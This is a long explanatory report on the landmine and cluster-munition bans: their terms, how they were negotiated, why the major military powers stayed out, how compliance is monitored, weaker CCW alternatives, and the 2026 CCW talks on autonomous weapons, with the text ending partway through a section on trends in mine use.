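# The landmine and cluster-munition bans without the major military powers, and what they suggest for AI agents

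## What do the two treaties ban, and how were they made?

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also known as the Ottawa Convention, completely bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them, touches them or comes close. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 does the same for weapons that scatter many small explosives, called submunitions, over an area. Most states have joined at least one of the treaties, but the United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither. The treaties are therefore a good test of what a ban can do without the strongest military powers, a question that now also arises for AI agents (AI systems that pursue goals over many steps, acting on computers or in the world with little supervision).

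### The weapons

An anti-personnel mine usually lies just under the soil or on the surface. It holds an explosive charge and a fuse that reacts to pressure or a pull on a tripwire, so nobody has to be there to fire it. Armies like this because a cheap device can slow down attackers for as long as it stays in the ground. But the fuse reacts the same way to a soldier during the war and to a farmer twenty years later. Warning people only partly helps. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (International Campaign to Ban Landmines, 2025) describes residents who know the danger and take the risk anyway because they have no other land to farm or no safer road to school.

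A cluster munition is a container, dropped from an aircraft or fired by artillery, that opens in mid-air and spreads bomblets over a wide area. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Monitor*, a news report on cluster bombs in Ukraine, many bomblets fail to explode on impact and then act as landmines for years. In Laos, the worst case, they still kill farmers and children more than 50 years after the bombing stopped. Mines Action Canada (2026) quotes one survivor, Phongsavath Manitong, who lost an arm and his eyesight to a cluster munition at 16 while walking home from school.

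*2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the demining charity Mines Advisory Group (MAG), reports that at least 65 states and other areas have confirmed or suspected anti-personnel mines in the ground. Mines Action Canada puts the number with cluster munition remnants at 29.

### The definitions

The legal text of the mine ban, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* (United Nations Mine Action Service, UNMAS), defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and able to incapacitate, injure or kill one or more people. Because the definition depends on the trigger, mines set off by vehicles stay legal, even with an anti-handling device, a booby trap that goes off when somebody tampers with the mine. Charges that a soldier fires by remote control are also legal under the treaty. The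 definition does cover homemade devices set off by their victims, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines counts these improvised mines as anti-personnel mines.

The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition "designed to disperse or release explosive submunitions", each of them lighter than 20 kilograms. The submunitions count as part of the weapon. Munitions that release only flares, smoke, pyrotechnics or chaff are exempt, as are those that serve exclusively for air defence and those that produce electrical or electronic effects. There is one more exemption, and the drafters wrote it narrowly. A munition with explosive submunitions escapes the ban only if it meets all of these conditions:

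- it holds fewer than ten of them;
- each weighs more than four kilograms;
- each can detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

Self-destruction means a built-in mechanism, separate from the main fuse, blows up the submunition. Self-deactivation means an essential part, such as a battery, runs out permanently, so a submunition that fails to destroy itself still becomes inoperable. The drafters allowed weapons like the German SMArt 155 artillery shell, which carries two sensor-guided submunitions. They reasoned that cluster munitions do harm by covering whole areas and leaving duds, so a weapon built to do neither is not the same kind of weapon.

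The cluster-munition treaty's exemption has no permitted failure rate, so a manufacturer cannot make an ordinary cluster bomb legal by showing that 99% of its bomblets explode. The Mine Ban Treaty is stricter and has no such technical exemption. It bans non-persistent mines, which are built to destroy and deactivate themselves after a set time, as well as mines that last for decades. The United States had wanted the treaty to allow non-persistent mines.

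### What members must do

Members of both treaties make nearly the same central promise. They agree "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon, to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or transfer it, or to help or encourage anyone else to do so. The promise holds even in wartime and against an enemy who uses the weapon. Neither treaty allows reservations, which states often attach when they join an agreement to opt out of single articles.

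Members must also deal with existing weapons, by deadlines that run from the day the treaty takes effect for each state.

| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy stockpiles | 4 years, no extension | 8 years, extensions of up to 4 years |
| Clear contaminated land | 10 years, renewable extensions of up to 10 | 10 years, renewable extensions of up to 5 |
| Help victims | Every member "in a position to do so" | Every member with victims in areas it controls |
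| Ratifications needed to start | 40 | 30 |
| In force since | 1 March 1999 | 1 August 2010 |

On paper, the deadline for destroying stockpiles is the strict one. Greece should have destroyed its last anti-personnel mines by 1 March 2008 and Ukraine by 1 June 2010, but both still had stocks in late 2025. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines lists both as in violation.

The clearance deadline has proved flexible. A member that cannot finish in time can ask the other members for an extension, which they grant by majority vote. Its request explains the delay and sets out what it has done and what money it has. Thirteen states asked for more time in the first ten months of 2025. Of the 32 members that then had a clearance deadline, 26 had been working on clearance for at least 20 years. In the meantime, a member must mark, monitor and fence its minefields to keep civilians out, which probably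 matters more to the people living nearby than the deadline does.

Both treaties let members keep live weapons for training deminers and testing detection equipment, up to the "minimum number absolutely necessary", a limit nobody has quantified. In 2025, 62 members of the Mine Ban Treaty kept mines for these purposes, with Bangladesh and Finland each holding more than 12,000.

The later treaty goes much further in helping victims. The Mine Ban Treaty treats care for survivors as a form of international aid, which states give if they can. The Convention on Cluster Munitions requires the state where the victims live to provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support, draw up a plan and a budget, and name an office responsible for the work. Its definition of a victim also includes the families and communities of the dead and injured.

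The cluster convention also requires members to urge non-members to join and to make their "best efforts" to discourage them from using cluster munitions. However, the same article lets members take part in joint military operations with non-members.

### The Ottawa and Oslo processes

Both treaties came out of frustration with the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the United Nations framework for restricting particular weapons. The major military powers belong to the CCW, and it decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

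Six aid and human rights organisations, several of which worked with mine victims, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992 and called for a total ban. In January 1996, according to the Wikipedia article *Ottawa Treaty*, CCW members met in Geneva to revise their own rules on mines but could not agree on the reforms. That April an Austrian diplomat at the talks, Werner Ehrlich, informally wrote a first draft of a complete ban. It gave states one year to destroy their stockpiles and five to clear their land, compared with four and ten years in the final treaty. In May the CCW members agreed on a revised protocol that restricted mines but did not ban them.

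Canada took the matter out of the CCW. It invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa in October 1996. At the end of the meeting, its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return within about a year to sign a treaty. Austria wrote the drafts, a conference in Brussels in June 1997 gathered support, and negotiators adopted the text in Oslo on 18 September 1997. In December, 122 states signed it in Ottawa. The campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, received that year's Nobel Peace Prize.

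Norway repeated the method a decade later. When CCW members failed in November 2006 to agree on negotiating a cluster munitions treaty, Norway called a conference in Oslo for February 2007. The governments that signed up there promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 banning cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". The phrase didn't specify which weapons those were, and much of the later bargaining was about that question. According to a United Nations record of the final conference, a meeting in Wellington in February 2008 forwarded a draft to the closing negotiations, which Ireland hosted in Dublin in May. Delegates adopted the convention there on 30 May. It opened for signature on 3 and 4 December, according to Humanity & Inclusion (2026), one of the aid groups that had founded the mine campaign. CCW members negotiated on cluster munitions for nearly seven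 weeks during 2008 but ended the year without a text.

Governments that wanted a ban wrote each treaty among themselves. The Mine Ban Treaty could enter into force once any 40 states had ratified it, and the cluster convention once any 30 had, so no particular state could hold up either treaty. By contrast, the nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and it is still not in force. The drawback of the Ottawa and Oslo method was that the states with the largest arsenals could choose not to take part.

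### Who watches compliance

Neither treaty set up an inspectorate. Each member reports to the UN Secretary-General by 30 April every year on the types and numbers of weapons it holds and has destroyed, the land that still needs clearing, and its progress. Members also meet, usually once a year, to discuss problems and vote on extensions, and they hold larger review conferences at least five years apart. Each government must pass the national laws needed to carry out the treaty, including criminal penalties. According to the campaign, more than 50 members of the Mine Ban Treaty have not done this properly.

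If one member suspects another of breaking the Mine Ban Treaty, it can send a request for clarification through the Secretary-General, and the accused state has 28 days to reply. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the matter can go to the next meeting of members, or to a special meeting if a third of them want one. That meeting can vote to send up to nine experts, who must give at least 72 hours' notice and may stay for up to 14 days, with no more than seven at any one site. The host may shield sensitive equipment and areas from them. Afterwards, the members can ask the state to fix the problem by a set date and can suggest further steps under international law. The treaty does not provide for fines, trade penalties or loss of membership.

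The cluster convention's procedure for checking compliance is even weaker than the mine ban treaty's. It keeps the request for clarification but drops the expert missions, and it lets members adopt stronger procedures later. It does mention the International Court of Justice as an option for settling disputes.

A recent dispute shows how the procedure works when the accused government denies the charge. On 24 July 2025 Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used it for the first time, sending the Secretary-General a request through its ambassador in New York that accused Cambodia, also a member, of laying mines along their disputed border. Cambodia rejected the charge. At the members' annual meeting that December, Thailand proposed an independent fact-finding mission. By the ministry's account, its foreign minister asked what would happen after the next casualty if a member could plant mines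 and deny it "without consequence". Thailand's *Right of Reply 2*, a statement from the same meeting, argued that Cambodia would accept the mission if it were acting in good faith. Almost a year later, it was still unclear who had laid the mines. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press story on the newest Landmine Monitor, attributes the use of mines on that border to "unconfirmed actors".

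The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor does most of the routine monitoring. The mine campaign created it in June 1998, and it has followed both treaties since 2010. Its researchers compare official reports with press and field information and publish their findings on every country, including non-members. Governments pay for much of this, and the United States helps fund the work on contamination and casualties. The campaign describes the Monitor as "not a technical verification system or a formal inspection regime". It relies on public information and does not report from war zones. It is probably good at counting casualties and cleared land, but much less good at finding a hidden stockpile. The organisation that produces it wants the bans to succeed, but the Monitor has been willing to name members that break them.

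### Who belongs

On 1 November 2025 the Mine Ban Treaty had 166 members. Lebanon has since joined, and Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left, citing the threat to their security in a region that borders Russia. The treaty now has 162 members, the figure ABC News and MAG both reported in November 2026, and 35 states remain outside it. Ukraine is still a member, but has declared that it is suspending the treaty, which the text does not allow.

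The Convention on Cluster Munitions had 112 members in September 2026, and another 12 states had signed without ratifying. Vanuatu joined in September 2025, six months after Lithuania became the first country to leave.

The main holdouts, meaning states that possess, make or want the weapon and have not joined, are largely the same for both treaties. They include the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran, Egypt, Myanmar and the two Koreas. Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only France and the United Kingdom have joined the two treaties. More states are outside the cluster convention than the Mine Ban Treaty. Brazil, Greece, Romania, Thailand and Ukraine joined only the Mine Ban Treaty, and Poland now belongs to neither.

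## Why did the major powers stay out, and would a weaker treaty with them have done more?

Of the four largest holdouts, only the United States tried to negotiate terms on which it could join the Mine Ban Treaty. Russia, China and India at most sent observers to the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997. Softer terms might have persuaded the United States to join, but probably not the other three, which openly wanted to keep their mines. All four accepted a weaker agreement on mines within the CCW, and that agreement's record gives some idea of what a softer treaty can do.

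### What the United States asked for

On 18 August 1997, only two weeks before the Oslo talks opened, the United States announced that it would take part and would ask for changes to the treaty. Leklem, writing for the Arms Control Association at the time, listed an exception for anti-personnel mines on the Korean Peninsula and a new definition of a mine that would spare some American anti-tank systems. The US negotiators also asked for more time, which Garamone (1997), a US military journalist, put at nine years. Velin (1997), in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, a detailed account of the conference, adds that they wanted a right to leave the treaty if attacked.

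When Clinton announced on 17 September 1997 that he would not sign the landmine ban, he said that 37,000 American soldiers and their South Korean allies faced an army of a million, 27 miles from Seoul, and that mines would slow an invasion until reinforcements arrived (*Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*, 1997). He did not count these mines as part of the humanitarian problem because they lay in marked fields in the demilitarised zone, where nobody lived. *U.S. Requirements for Landmines in Korea* (White House, 1997) gave 2006 as the target for having alternatives ready.

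The dispute over anti-tank mines was more technical. The American system scattered anti-personnel mines among the anti-tank mines to keep enemy soldiers from removing the anti-tank mines. Other armies fixed anti-handling devices to the anti-tank mine itself, which the treaty allows. Clinton complained that this exception covered other countries' systems but not the American one. In Oslo his negotiators proposed to count an anti-personnel mine as an anti-handling device if it lay "near" an anti-tank mine. One negotiator compared this to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". The proposal failed, partly because nobody could say what "near" meant.

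Clinton had a reasonable case that the mines he wanted exempted were less dangerous to civilians than older ones. They destroyed themselves after a short time, and he said that in thousands of tests only one had self-destructed late, by an hour. But those results might not hold in war, and the exemption would also have looked unfair. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire*, analysts thought the drafters were reluctant to exempt an expensive weapon made mainly by the United States while banning cheap ones that poor countries could make.

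Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to support some of the American requests, but the countries with the most mines in the ground were not. Any concession needed a two-thirds majority. African states made up about a third of the participants, enough to block one, and they stayed united. Late in the talks Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned Clinton to discuss dropping every American demand except a long delay. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines and the strictest governments denounced the idea. The United States then withdrew its proposals instead of forcing a vote it expected to lose.

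Of all the requests, the delay would have weakened the treaty least, since it left the final rule intact. But even with nine years' grace, the United States would probably have reached the deadline with nothing to replace its mines. Clinton directed the Pentagon to develop alternatives so that the United States could stop using anti-personnel mines outside Korea by 2003 and in Korea by 2006, but his successor abandoned both targets. The United States might not have joined at all, because the Senate has to approve treaties by a two-thirds vote, and in 1999 it rejected the nuclear test ban that Clinton had signed in 1996.

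The exception for Korea would have done more damage, because every government with a dangerous border could have asked for its own. These included several governments whose mines the campaign most wanted to remove.

### Why Russia, China and India kept their mines

Russia has given much the same reasons for staying out of the mine ban for years, though its tone has varied. The Monitor's *Russian Federation Mine Ban Policy* lists three from 2009: mines were militarily useful, Russia had no workable alternative, and it would struggle to pay for destroying its large stockpile within the treaty's four-year deadline. In October 2017 Russian diplomats said they did "not exclude" joining one day. By November 2020 they were calling membership "not advisable". They told the UN General Assembly that mines were an effective way to secure Russia's borders and, according to a later Monitor edition, that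 they doubted the treaty's reliability because it had no means of making violators comply.

That last complaint is fair, since members cannot impose penalties. But it is probably not what keeps Russia out, because Russia did not come to Oslo to argue for stronger checks. Minsk Dialogue (2026) cites Roman Dolgov, a Russian specialist on the mine ban, who says Moscow stays out because it sees mines as a cost-effective means of defence and considers its existing obligations "sufficient". Belarus, Russia's close ally, reached a different conclusion and joined in 2003.

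China presents the mine as a defensive weapon. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement of The Chinese Observer Delegation at the Fifth Meeting* (2003) describes mines as a means for states to "resist foreign invasion" and adds that China's defence policy rules out laying them abroad. Chinese diplomats told the treaty's members that they shared its aim and were working towards it by other means. In a later statement, the ministry explained that China prefers the CCW because it wants defence needs and humanitarian concerns "addressed in a balanced way". In practice, China has kept the option of using mines. According to the Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy* profile of China, an official said in 2011 that the country maintained a small number of minefields "for national defense".

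India justifies staying out by pointing to its long borders and the price of alternatives to mines. Its diplomats have said for years that eliminating mines will be much easier once something else can do the same defensive job at a reasonable cost. India observed the Oslo negotiations but did not adopt the text. It prefers the CCW's rules on mines, which it says respect the "legitimate defence requirements of states especially those with long borders" (quoted in the Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy* profile of India).

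A Korean exception or a transition period for American mines would have changed none of this. Delegates in Oslo told Velin that China and Russia would not sign any clear ban in the foreseeable future, so weakening the text for the United States would gain one country at most. One senior source disagreed and thought the treaty's loose definitions and weak verification had cut off Russia, China and India. Stronger verification might have answered Russia's later complaint, but it would also have required foreign inspectors at Russian, Chinese and Indian arms depots, and it is hard to imagine any of the three accepting that.

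### The same powers on cluster munitions

All four stayed away from the Dublin negotiations in 2008, the United States for military reasons. A Pentagon policy from that year, signed by Defense Secretary Robert Gates, called cluster munitions "legitimate weapons with clear military utility". One cluster shell can hit a spread-out target, such as an artillery battery or a column of vehicles, that would otherwise require many ordinary shells. The Pentagon argued that giving up cluster munitions could also harm civilians, because the larger barrages needed to replace them would destroy more around the target.

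Russia objects to the convention itself as well as to losing the weapon. It calls cluster munitions a lawful weapon with a significant role in its defence. In 2017, according to the Monitor's *Russian Federation Cluster Munition Ban Policy*, it also accused the drafters of tailoring the definition to suit states that wanted to preserve "their one-sided military and technical advantages", and of trying to carve up the market. The accusation has a basis, because only countries with advanced arms industries can make the sensor-guided weapons that the convention exempts. However, Russia has such an industry. The Monitor's list of its stockpile includes a Grad rocket with two sensor-fuzed submunitions and a Smerch rocket with five, so both would meet at least the exemption's limit on the number of submunitions. The rest of the arsenal, which includes another Smerch rocket that carries 600, would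 not.

Cost also mattered. Russia said in 2009 that getting rid of its obsolete cluster munitions would take a long time and a great deal of money. In 2011 it described its stockpile as similar in size to the American one, which was then 5.5 million weapons.

According to the Monitor's *India Cluster Munition Ban Policy*, India has never explained its position on joining the convention or attended one of its meetings, even as an observer. It acknowledges concern about "irresponsible use" but regards the weapons as legitimate, and it makes, imports and exports them. China has also acknowledged the humanitarian problem but prefers to discuss it in the CCW.

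### Strict rules or wide membership

Most treaty-making involves a choice between asking a lot of a few states and asking a little of many. The best-known analysis of this choice is *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom. It responds to scholars, chiefly Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who had noticed that states mostly obey their treaties without any threat of punishment. The Chayeses concluded that violations usually come from vague rules or a lack of money and skill, and that help works better than sanctions.

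Downs and his colleagues thought this record was misleading. Governments decide which treaties to write and which to join, so high compliance may only mean that they promised what they would have done anyway. Downs and his colleagues called a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. In a deep treaty, each state has more to gain by cheating while the others comply. A state complies only if it expects the punishment to outweigh that gain, so deeper treaties need stronger enforcement.

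By this measure the Mine Ban Treaty is very deep for Russia or the United States and shallow for a peaceful island state with no mines. Because the treaty also has almost no enforcement, the theory predicts that states which rely on mines will stay out, or will join and then break the rules when it matters. The four powers stayed out. Angola is an example of a state that joined and broke the rules. It belonged to the African group that insisted in Oslo on an unambiguous ban, signed the treaty in December 1997, and laid mines again when its civil war resumed the following year, before it had ratified.

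Michael Gilligan softened this conclusion in 2004 by pointing out that the trade-off depends on every member accepting the same level of obligation. If members can take on different duties, a treaty can attract many states without being weak for all of them. The CCW works a little like this, since each state picks which protocols to join. The longer timetable the United States wanted in Oslo would have been another example. But different duties are easier to accept in a treaty on pollution or tariffs than in one whose supporters want to make a weapon shameful for everybody.

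Downs, Rocke and Barsoom added a qualification in 1998, arguing that a group can end up with deeper rules if it starts with the most committed states and admits others as their views change than if it starts with everyone. This fairly describes the Ottawa method. That approach depends on the other states changing their minds, and 29 years after the signing, none of the four powers has joined.

A model that treats each state's interests as fixed also leaves out governments that change their minds during the negotiations and may then accept a rule they would have rejected at the start. Velin noted that many countries had changed their policies on mines in the two years before Oslo, while the campaign was under way. These changes were most common among states that relied little on mines for defence.

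### Amended Protocol II: softer rules that bind all four

The CCW's Amended Protocol II is the nearest thing to the softer treaty that critics of Ottawa had in mind. It is the revised protocol that CCW members agreed on in May 1996, and the United States, Russia, China and India all belong to it. Its main rules are:

- Every anti-personnel mine must contain enough metal, the equivalent of eight grams of iron, for an ordinary detector to find it.
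- Mines that aircraft, rockets or artillery scatter must destroy themselves. No more than 10% may fail to do so within 30 days, and a backup must leave at most one in a thousand working after 120 days.
- Soldiers may lay longer-lasting mines by hand only in areas that they mark, fence and watch, with some exceptions during combat.
- Armies must record where they put mines and clear them without delay once the fighting ends.
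- Nobody may direct mines at civilians or use them indiscriminately.

The rules apply in civil wars as well as wars between states. Members could postpone the technical requirements for up to nine years, the same period the United States later requested in Oslo. The definition is also looser because it covers mines "primarily" designed for a person to set off, a word the Oslo negotiators left out.

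These rules have probably done some good. Deminers find a mine with metal in it far more easily than a plastic one. Liu (2004) said in *Statement by Mr. LIU Jieyi, Head of the Chinese Observer Delegation* that China had suspended exports of anti-personnel mines in 1996 in the context of the protocol. India has told other members it stopped making undetectable mines in 1997. Much of this evidence is self-reported, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs is not a neutral source for its claim that China has strictly abided by the protocol since joining in 1998. The protocol was shallow in Downs's sense for the United States, because American scatterable mines already self-destructed.

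Russia joined the protocol in 2005, and its 2022 invasion of Ukraine was the hardest test so far. The Moscow Times (2022), citing the new Landmine Monitor, reported that by November Russian forces had used at least seven types of anti-personnel mine there, some made as recently as 2021. Using them did not in itself violate the protocol. One newer Russian mine, the POM-3, lands by rocket, senses footsteps and destroys itself after a set time. The protocol allows such a mine, so to show that Russia had broken the rules in a particular place, an investigator would need to know whether soldiers had fenced the field, recorded its position or left a longer-lasting mine where civilians would walk. The protocol does forbid booby-trapping the bodies of the dead outright, which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, accused retreating Russian troops of doing in April 2022.

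The difference in proof matters a great deal when a treaty has no inspectors. A photograph of a freshly laid mine is strong evidence that an army broke a ban, but under Amended Protocol II it leaves the main facts open, and the army can answer that it followed the rules. CCW members review the protocol at yearly conferences and exchange reports, but nobody has the power to inspect. So bringing Russia into a softer agreement gave other governments a legal basis for complaints about how it uses mines, but did not stop it from developing new ones or laying them in large numbers. The Mine Ban Treaty did not stop it either. Russia was never going to join that treaty, so the softer protocol is the only set of mine rules that binds it.

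### The cluster munitions protocol that failed in 2011

Three years after the Dublin conference, governments had to decide whether to create a similar second tier for cluster munitions. The United States led an effort to add a protocol on them to the CCW. Russia had opposed such talks for years. In 2006 the Russian diplomat Anatoly Antonov rejected restricting ammunition "artificially and groundlessly declared" to be especially dangerous. In 2011, according to the Monitor, Russia changed its position and supported the American effort. China, India and Israel also backed it.

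The draft considered at the review conference in Geneva that November would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. States could have kept newer ones if these had a safeguard such as a self-destruct mechanism, or if no more than 1% of their submunitions failed to explode. States could also have delayed applying the rule on newer munitions for up to 12 years and kept using weapons that did not meet it.

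American officials argued that the protocol would cover the most important arsenals, since they estimated that states outside the Convention on Cluster Munitions held 85 to 90% of the world's stocks. The ban on older weapons alone would have covered more than two million American cluster munitions, over a third of the country's stockpile. No other proposal under discussion would have put legal limits on American or Russian cluster munitions.

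Opponents called the draft a step back. Fifty states signed a joint statement against it on the last day, and the talks collapsed. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which oversees the Geneva Conventions, warned that governments had never adopted a treaty on the laws of war that was weaker than one already in force. The protocol would also have put members of the convention in an awkward position, because they had promised to discourage every use of cluster munitions and it would have treated some uses by their allies as acceptable.

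They had good reason to distrust the technical standards. In 2006, Israel fired M85 bomblets into southern Lebanon. The M85 had a self-destruct mechanism and an advertised failure rate of around 1%, but researchers working with Norwegian People's Aid, a demining charity, later estimated from what they found on the ground that about 10% had failed. A protocol that required only a self-destruct mechanism would have allowed the M85.

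The delay was the weakest part of the deal. Russia began using cluster munitions in Ukraine in February 2022, and the Monitor's update that May listed at least six types. Even if the protocol had taken effect the day the conference ended, a 12-year postponement would have run until November 2023. Russia could have signed, postponed compliance, and still fired any of its post-1980 weapons in the first year and a half of the war without breaking the new rule. It would have had to give up its older stock, which armies tend to retire anyway.

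The case for the protocol has grown stronger with time. If it had been adopted, the postponement would have ended by now, and weapons without any safeguard would be illegal for Russia and the United States. But CCW states never returned to the subject after 2011, and Russia has not proposed that they should. The fifty states protected a strict standard but left the largest arsenals with no rules beyond the general laws of war. That tradeoff was probably acceptable because the draft would have required so little in its first 12 years, though a version with a much shorter delay would have been harder to reject.

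### Autonomous weapons in 2026

The same forum, the CCW, is now deciding what to do about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person ordering each strike. This time there is no treaty outside the CCW, so governments that want a strict treaty have not yet had to choose between two texts.

CCW states set up the current expert talks in 2023, with a mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The Netherlands chaired them and revised a draft after each session. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate from it. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026) reported that the number had passed 70 a year later. The United States and Russia were not among them. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that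 month that diplomats feared the two would prevent agreement. The experts did adopt a report, but in a much weakened form.

The review conference of 16 to 21 November 2026 was supposed to turn this work into treaty negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer then suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject.

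The conference began badly. Russia held up the opening day with a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). By the middle of the week the campaign's count of governments in favour of binding rules had reached 98, the figure in the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That is more than the 89 that adopted the Mine Ban Treaty in Oslo. In the CCW, though, one objection was enough. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording as it shrank:

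| When | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, final text | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. To keep Russia and the United States on board, the majority gave up one phrase after another and ended with a task whose legal outcome is still undecided. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes the result as a two-year period in which countries may propose rules that could be binding or optional.

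Løvold blames both the United States and Russia, but writes for a newsletter from Lex International, a group that advocates stronger rules. Other accounts support the main point about the United States. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, lists it among the states that opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the United States, like Russia, wants more freedom to develop such weapons. Delay gives both powers what they want, so neither has had to defend an alternative treaty.

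India and China have not been eager either. When the General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, India and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. The United States voted in favour, so it was willing to discuss the subject, even though it resisted a negotiating mandate in 2026.

Some officials were more positive. Switzerland's foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the new mandate a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass could be half full or half empty. Optimists can point out that Russia and the United States have agreed to work on a text by 2028 and will be bound by it if they accept it. But the CCW's record makes a strict rule unlikely. Its members spent years on cluster munitions without reaching an agreement, and their agreement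 on mines let all four powers keep their mines.

Leaving the existing talks to negotiate a separate treaty, as Canada and Norway did, may work less well for autonomous weapons. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, 2021) compares these weapons with mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, and concludes that the older campaigns' strategy transfers badly. Mines are a distinct kind of object that a treaty can define by their trigger, whereas autonomy is a function that many different weapons can have. The same drone may find its own target on one mission and wait for a human operator on the next. Armed forces also expect much more from autonomy than they ever did from mines, so it is harder to persuade them to do without it. The paper recommends asking for a duty to keep humans in control of the use of force instead of a ban on a category of weapon.

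Their advice would help with the definition but make compliance harder to check, because a photograph of a drone does not show whether a person approved the strike. The treaty would then have the same problem as Amended Protocol II, under which an outsider has to know how soldiers used a weapon before calling it illegal. A treaty among willing states could still bind its members and their arms industries, and set the standard that later entrants have to meet.

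States can get around the veto by going to the General Assembly, which decides by majority. It launched the talks that produced the 2017 nuclear weapons ban, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. States can also negotiate at a conference called by a single government, as they did in Ottawa and Oslo. Løvold concludes that states serious about the problem will now have to pursue the protections that the CCW failed to deliver "elsewhere", but does not name a government that has offered to host talks.

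## Have the treaties reduced use and casualties?

Far fewer governments lay anti-personnel mines today than in the late 1990s, and members of both treaties have mostly kept their promise not to use the banned weapons. Recorded casualties fell by about two thirds between 1999 and 2013 but have doubled since. The treaties probably explain most of the stockpile destruction and part of the clearance, but the casualty figures depend mainly on where people are fighting and how well anyone can count the victims.

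### Governments that lay mines

In 1998 and 1999, 15 governments laid or probably laid anti-personnel mines, according to *Banning Antipersonnel Mines* (2014), the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's review of the treaty's first 15 years. A decade later the number had fallen to two, according to the Monitor's 2009 edition, as cited by the reference website Global Issues. Landmine Monitor (2018), Landmine Monitor (2019) and Landmine Monitor (2021) each confirmed new use by only one government, Myanmar's.

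| Period | Governments that laid anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|
| 1998–99 | 15: Afghanistan, Angola, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Guinea-Bissau, Israel, Myanmar, Russia, Senegal, Somalia, Sri Lanka, Sudan, Turkey, Yugoslavia |
| 2008–09 | 2: Myanmar, Russia |
| 2016–17 | 2: Myanmar, Syria |
| Late 2017 to October 2019 | 1: Myanmar |
| Mid-2020 to October 2021 | 1: Myanmar |
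| Mid-2021 to October 2022 | 2: Myanmar, Russia |
| Mid-2024 to 2026 | 5: Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Ukraine |

The drop after 1999 looks a little steeper than it was, because the first row includes likely use and the later rows include only use that researchers could confirm. In 2021, for example, the Monitor had indications of new mines from the previous year's war over Nagorno-Karabakh but could not establish who had laid them, so neither Armenia nor Azerbaijan is on the list. The table also leaves out some years of heavy use. The most extensive mine-laying of the treaty's first 15 years took place in 2001 and 2002 on the border between India and Pakistan, neither of which has joined the treaty.

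A count of the governments that use mines also omits the scale of each one's use. Russia has used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine since February 2022, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines calls this the most widespread use in decades. In Myanmar, the army has laid mines every year since the Monitor began, and so have many of the groups fighting it. Almost two thirds of the country's townships have some contamination, according to a 2026 Monitor co-author quoted by ABC News. A Myanmar defence official told the Monitor in 2019 that the army no longer used mines, except that small units in border areas laid them around their quarters and soldiers put them around microwave towers and camps that came under sniper fire.

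Reports on Iran and North Korea describe mine-laying along their borders, on a much smaller scale. Still, the 2020s may well be worse than the late 1990s when measured by the number of mines in the ground rather than the number of governments laying them.

### Members before and after joining

The simple comparison most favorable to the treaty is between joiners and non-joiners among the 15 governments that used mines in 1998 and 1999. Twelve have since joined the Mine Ban Treaty, counting Serbia for Yugoslavia. The Monitor's later lists show none of the 12 as a confirmed user after it joined, although allegations against Sudan and Turkey were still unresolved in 2014. The other three, Israel, Myanmar and Russia, did not join, and all have used mines since 2009.

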